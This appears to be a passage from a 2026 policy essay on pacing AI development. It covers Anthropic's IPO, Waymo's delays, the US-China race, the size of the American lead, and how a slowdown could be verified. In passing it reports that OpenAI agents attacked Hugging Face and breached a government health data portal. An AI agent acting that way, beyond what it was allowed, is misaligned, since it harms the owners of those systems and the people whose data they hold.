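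Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in its November IPO, two months after Amodei had called for slower progress. Before the IPO, its expected valuation had fallen from up to $2 trillion in early October to as little as $1.1 trillion in some investors' estimates. The timing suggests causes other than Amodei's call. The first cut to the valuation followed a briefing on Anthropic's finances, and another came after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on November 5. Investors then paid $83 a share, above the range Anthropic had asked for, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. They paid this despite the chance of a crackdown by the next Congress, which Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) lists among their worries.

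On Mowshowitz's reading, however, Anthropic made clear in its registration statement that it would admit evaluators but wouldn't pace development on its own. It also warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors. The sale therefore shows that investors will fund a company whose head recommends a joint slowdown, but not whether they would fund one that slowed down alone.

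Anthropic's slower growth in the summer is better evidence of what investors and customers punish. Revenue rose 145% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The government's intervention in June may also have contributed, but the published accounts don't separate its effect. After Opus 5.5 came out, the annual run rate rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion. The release probably helped, though other things were also changing.

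Outsiders may also mistake caution for weakness. Google had opened Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users. In the same commentary, Mowshowitz judged it almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5, because otherwise people would be hearing about it "very loudly". He may have been right, but a company that was taking a long time to test an excellent model would look much the same from outside.

Anthropic went a little further at the end of November, when it voluntarily postponed training its next generation of models. A month earlier, it had told investors that slowing frontier development had to be a joint effort. It had also just raised more money in a share sale than any company before it. Amodei then published his second essay on pacing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sets out the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed. One is a speed limit to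 prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would develop its own successors without people. Such a law would also bind competitors. It is too early to know whether Anthropic will lose customers because of the postponement.

### Waymo's own race

Waymo still loses little in sales by waiting. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, had only about $28 million more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so the shortcut used for Anthropic puts the whole division's loss from a quarter's delay at that amount. Even if all of the division's revenue had been Waymo's and had grown as fast as Waymo's rides in California, the delay would have cost about $130 million, less than one-hundredth of Anthropic's loss.

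The pressure on Waymo comes more from its public targets for rides and cars and its new debts. The cars it is buying to meet those targets are expensive and lose value even when idle, so Waymo now loses money when a manager delays an expansion.

California's freeway ban in November tested how Waymo would respond to that pressure. Waymo stopped freeway rides in other states too, although it was probably far short of its December target. Until Waymo resumes them, human drivers have an advantage on some of the longest and most expensive trips, because they can still take the freeway to the airport.

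## Does rivalry between states leave time for it?

The United States and China also compete in driverless cars. Pony.ai, a Chinese company founded in 2016, had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue up 691.2% to $12.1 million* (2026). That is about half of Waymo's fleet, though Pony.ai started seven years after Google. In November 2025, it had announced a target of 3,000 cars for 2026. Caixin's *Pony AI Plans to Triple Robotaxi Fleet to 3,000 by 2026* (2025) described this as tripling the fleet, which implies that the number of cars roughly doubled in the next seven months. Of its two main Chinese rivals, Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, reported in late 2025 that it had passed 250,000 driverless rides a week, and WeRide reported about 750 robotaxis. Both have probably grown since.

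At a Senate hearing in February 2026, executives from Waymo and Tesla cited Chinese competition when they asked for national rules on self-driving cars. Federal law at the time let a manufacturer deploy only 2,500 vehicles a year without the controls a human driver needs. Members of Congress who wanted a higher limit also warned that China would otherwise dominate the industry.

That may be a good reason to change the law, but a cautious year at Waymo would not be a national emergency. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars carmakers from selling cars with Chinese self-driving software in the United States from the 2027 model year, so Baidu can't take over the Phoenix market while Waymo waits. Waymo could still lose sales in cities such as London, where Baidu also wants to operate.

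Delay can lead to injuries too. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had, or 3.1 fewer per million miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, parking the whole fleet for three months would mean about 155 more injury crashes if people drove all those miles instead. The true number would be lower, because Waymo's cars drive many of those miles without passengers and people wouldn't need to replace them. RAND was right to count this kind of harm. But the extra crashes would stop when the cars returned to service, and China would have gained no power over the United States in the meantime.

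### The case for speed

The Trump administration thinks a country that falls behind in AI could lose far more than sales. It now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters on November 20 (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). In September, around the time of a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, he had said the United States was not going to put on "brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He softened a little in November, when he told a Fox News correspondent after meeting Xi again that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

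Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, says that cyberattacks using AI come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is "for our labs to continue at the frontier", since a better American model can help protect American systems.

The first half of Bessent's argument is wrong as he put it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The second half is more convincing. Early access to Claude Mythos did help defenders, but Anthropic gave them that access without releasing the model to the public. Bessent's argument therefore supports building a strong model early and giving it to defenders, but it is a much weaker reason to sell the model to everyone in the same month.

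Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. If the faster side wins battles, each side has a reason to deploy a system before testing it thoroughly. Liao fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and that fatal mistakes will continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

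Waymo's method would help less here even if both armies wanted to use it. Waymo could drive millions of miles among the kinds of streets and drivers it would meet later, but an army can't gather much experience of a war before it starts. It has to rely on exercises and simulations, and a real enemy will try to do what the designers didn't expect.

### A race to build or a race to release?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, distinguish between racing to develop powerful models and racing to deploy them without enough oversight. They worry more about deployment, and think governments can deal with it industry by industry. If a Chinese company trains a better model, American hospitals don't have to let chatbots prescribe drugs immediately. Regulators can still ask for evidence first, and American patients will benefit if they do, whatever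 Chinese hospitals decide.

Rivalry between states seems to leave time for slow approval in medicine, law and banking, where a country that uses AI carelessly mostly harms its own people. Slow approval might reduce its economic growth somewhat, as with robotaxis, but wouldn't leave it defenceless.

The argument doesn't cover military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out of their analysis. It also does little to address accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The laboratory employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about development itself and asked for international work on ways to control its pace, not for the United States to stop alone. Those methods would take time to prepare, even if nobody needed them yet.

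### How long is the American lead?

Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", but the published estimates of the gap are in months. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

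Neither figure exactly measures the gap between the two countries. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but some are American, and a Chinese company can keep its strongest model closed. The British estimate covers only two models and one kind of work. Testers can also compare only the models they can access, so a company in either country may have a better one that it hasn't shown anyone.

A country with fewer chips also gets less from a similar model, because it can run fewer copies and will take longer to train the next one. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But a country with a slightly worse model could use it better. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, how well an army or a factory has adapted to AI matters more than who has the newest model,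 and test scores don't measure that.

The present gap is also an uncertain guide to how long the American lead would last if American companies slowed down. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by learning from American models and research, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer than it seems. If they could do as well without American work to follow, they would keep their pace and catch up sooner.

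In the earlier worked example of a staged release, a developer that tolerated one expected harm a week needed 61 weeks to reach everyone, or 34 if it kept counting the evidence from earlier stages. A rival four to seven months behind (about 17 to 30 weeks) would have an equally good model before the release was complete. To finish within four months, the developer would have to tolerate between two and four expected harms a week.

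But the rival wouldn't necessarily have taken the lead, because the first developer could have trained a better model in the meantime. A slow release loses a developer customers and revenue, which may eventually leave less money for training, but it doesn't directly reduce the developer's lead in capability, as slower research does.

### Spending the lead

Suppose American developers are L months ahead and cut their research to a fraction r of its former speed, while Chinese developers continue as before. Each month, the Americans make r months of progress and the Chinese make one, so the lead shrinks by 1 − r months. It lasts

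L / (1 − r) months

| Lead at the start | Lasts, if American research stops | Lasts, at half speed | Lasts, at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Slowing gently makes the lead last longer, but the extra time gained always equals the lead. At three-quarters speed, developers with a four-month lead would take 16 months to do 12 months' work, four months longer than at full speed. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels, which a lead of four to seven months can't provide.

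Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to go further and "pause advanced AI development with urgency", as she wrote in November. If the United States did this alone and Chinese laboratories carried on, it would lose its lead within months. Americans would then have little influence over how carefully the most capable models were tested, because Chinese companies would be making them. A pause might still do some good, since fewer companies would be close to the dangerous stage and none of those left would be racing an American rival. But if people lost control of a very powerful system in China, Americans would not be much safer than if it had happened in the United States.

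Slowing down only as much as the lead allows avoids that problem, but American companies would have to do it together. Each is usually only weeks ahead of the next, so a company that tried to use the country's four-month lead by itself would fall behind its American competitors long before it fell behind China. A private agreement to slow down might also break antitrust law, but legislation could solve both problems.

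The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed rules of this kind in August 2026. As Gan summarises them, developers would have to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, leaving less for making models more capable. Another rule would limit which model they could use for research, so that the newest one couldn't immediately speed up work on its successor. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a mild version of this. The rules would also cap the risk in any one month.

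Gan's model, which uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, helps show what could be gained from four months. At full speed, the laboratory needs 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. It uses half its computing power for capability research. Research speed is proportional to the square root of the computing power used, so halving that power reduces the speed only to about 71% of its original level. The laboratory's total computing power doubles every six months, so its research speed doubles every twelve.

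The work it completes in T months is therefore proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. For 18 months at full speed, this is 1.83. With half the computing power, the laboratory must run until the same expression reaches 1.83 / 0.71, or about 2.59, which takes 22 months.

So the laboratory could halve its capability research throughout this period and finish about four months late. The computing power saved could raise the share for safety research from 5% to 30%. By the same calculation, a seven-month lead would allow a cut of about 68% in capability research, and a twelve-month lead a cut of about 85%. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, a short lead allows a large change in how a company uses its computers. The most important of these assumptions is the square-root rule. If progress depended more heavily on computing power, the same cut would cause a longer delay.

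The laboratory also has to use the time well. Gan distinguishes the danger of keeping a powerful model for another month from the danger of each step up in capability. Going slowly prolongs the first danger, and it reduces the second only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra months to make the next step safer.

Gan's 12-month limit on delay is longer than the estimated lead of four to seven months. More generally, a government may be unable to promise both a ceiling on risk and a date by which American companies will reach the next stage. If staying under the ceiling requires a 12-month delay and the lead is four months, the government has to give up one of the promises.

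The United States has no such law. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that on September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a responsible board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Auditors might one day help check that every company had slowed down. But the accord concerns how carefully companies work, and on the day he signed it Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

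### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

If both countries slowed down, the length of the American lead would no longer limit the extra time. They could take the year or two that Amodei wants, provided each could tell whether the other was keeping its word.

So far the United States and China have mostly talked. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold more talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according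 to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Before he left for China in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Shared testing methods wouldn't by themselves make anyone delay a release, but they could be a useful start, since two countries can't agree to hold back dangerous models if they disagree about which models are dangerous.

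Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let it act autonomously in major military operations. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. In China's account, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That account sets no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. According to the same article, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends that one.

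The agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is still vague. A commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had previously argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when they would apply. The next formal round of the US-China AI dialogue was scheduled for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

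The incident channel is the most concrete part of this. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other.

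A warning also depends on the company knowing what its agents have done. OpenAI took nine days to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing during those nine days.

### Could they check a slowdown?

An agreement to slow down would need much more than a hotline, but Gan cites research suggesting that some of the necessary checks are possible. Inspectors could detect and count large collections of chips, and monitoring the chips could reveal whether a developer had broken a limit on large training runs. Companies that rent out computing power can also tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one.

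They would find it harder to distinguish safety research from capability research, because both may involve training models and safety work can make a model more capable. A limit on the total size of training runs would therefore be easier to check than the shares the AI Futures Project proposes. Bessent's rule on military decisions would be even harder to check, since counting chips doesn't show whether an officer considered a strike before approving it.

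The American lead would make an imperfect agreement less risky for the United States. Suppose both countries stopped frontier research while the United States was four months ahead, and China secretly started again. If inspectors noticed after two months, the United States would still be two months ahead. China wouldn't have that protection if the Americans cheated, and an agreement that froze the gap would leave it permanently second. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes talks on cooperation harder. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

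Trump's confidence may help a little. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump feels free to approve talks because he believes the United States is ahead. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan said an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

For now, the United States is trying to lengthen its lead. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. If this works, American companies will have more time to slow down if they choose to. The limits also give China another reason to make its own chips, as Trump acknowledged when he said that "they'll make them themselves". American officials can partly track the chips that Nvidia sells under licence, but they would need China's permission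 to count chips made in Chinese factories.
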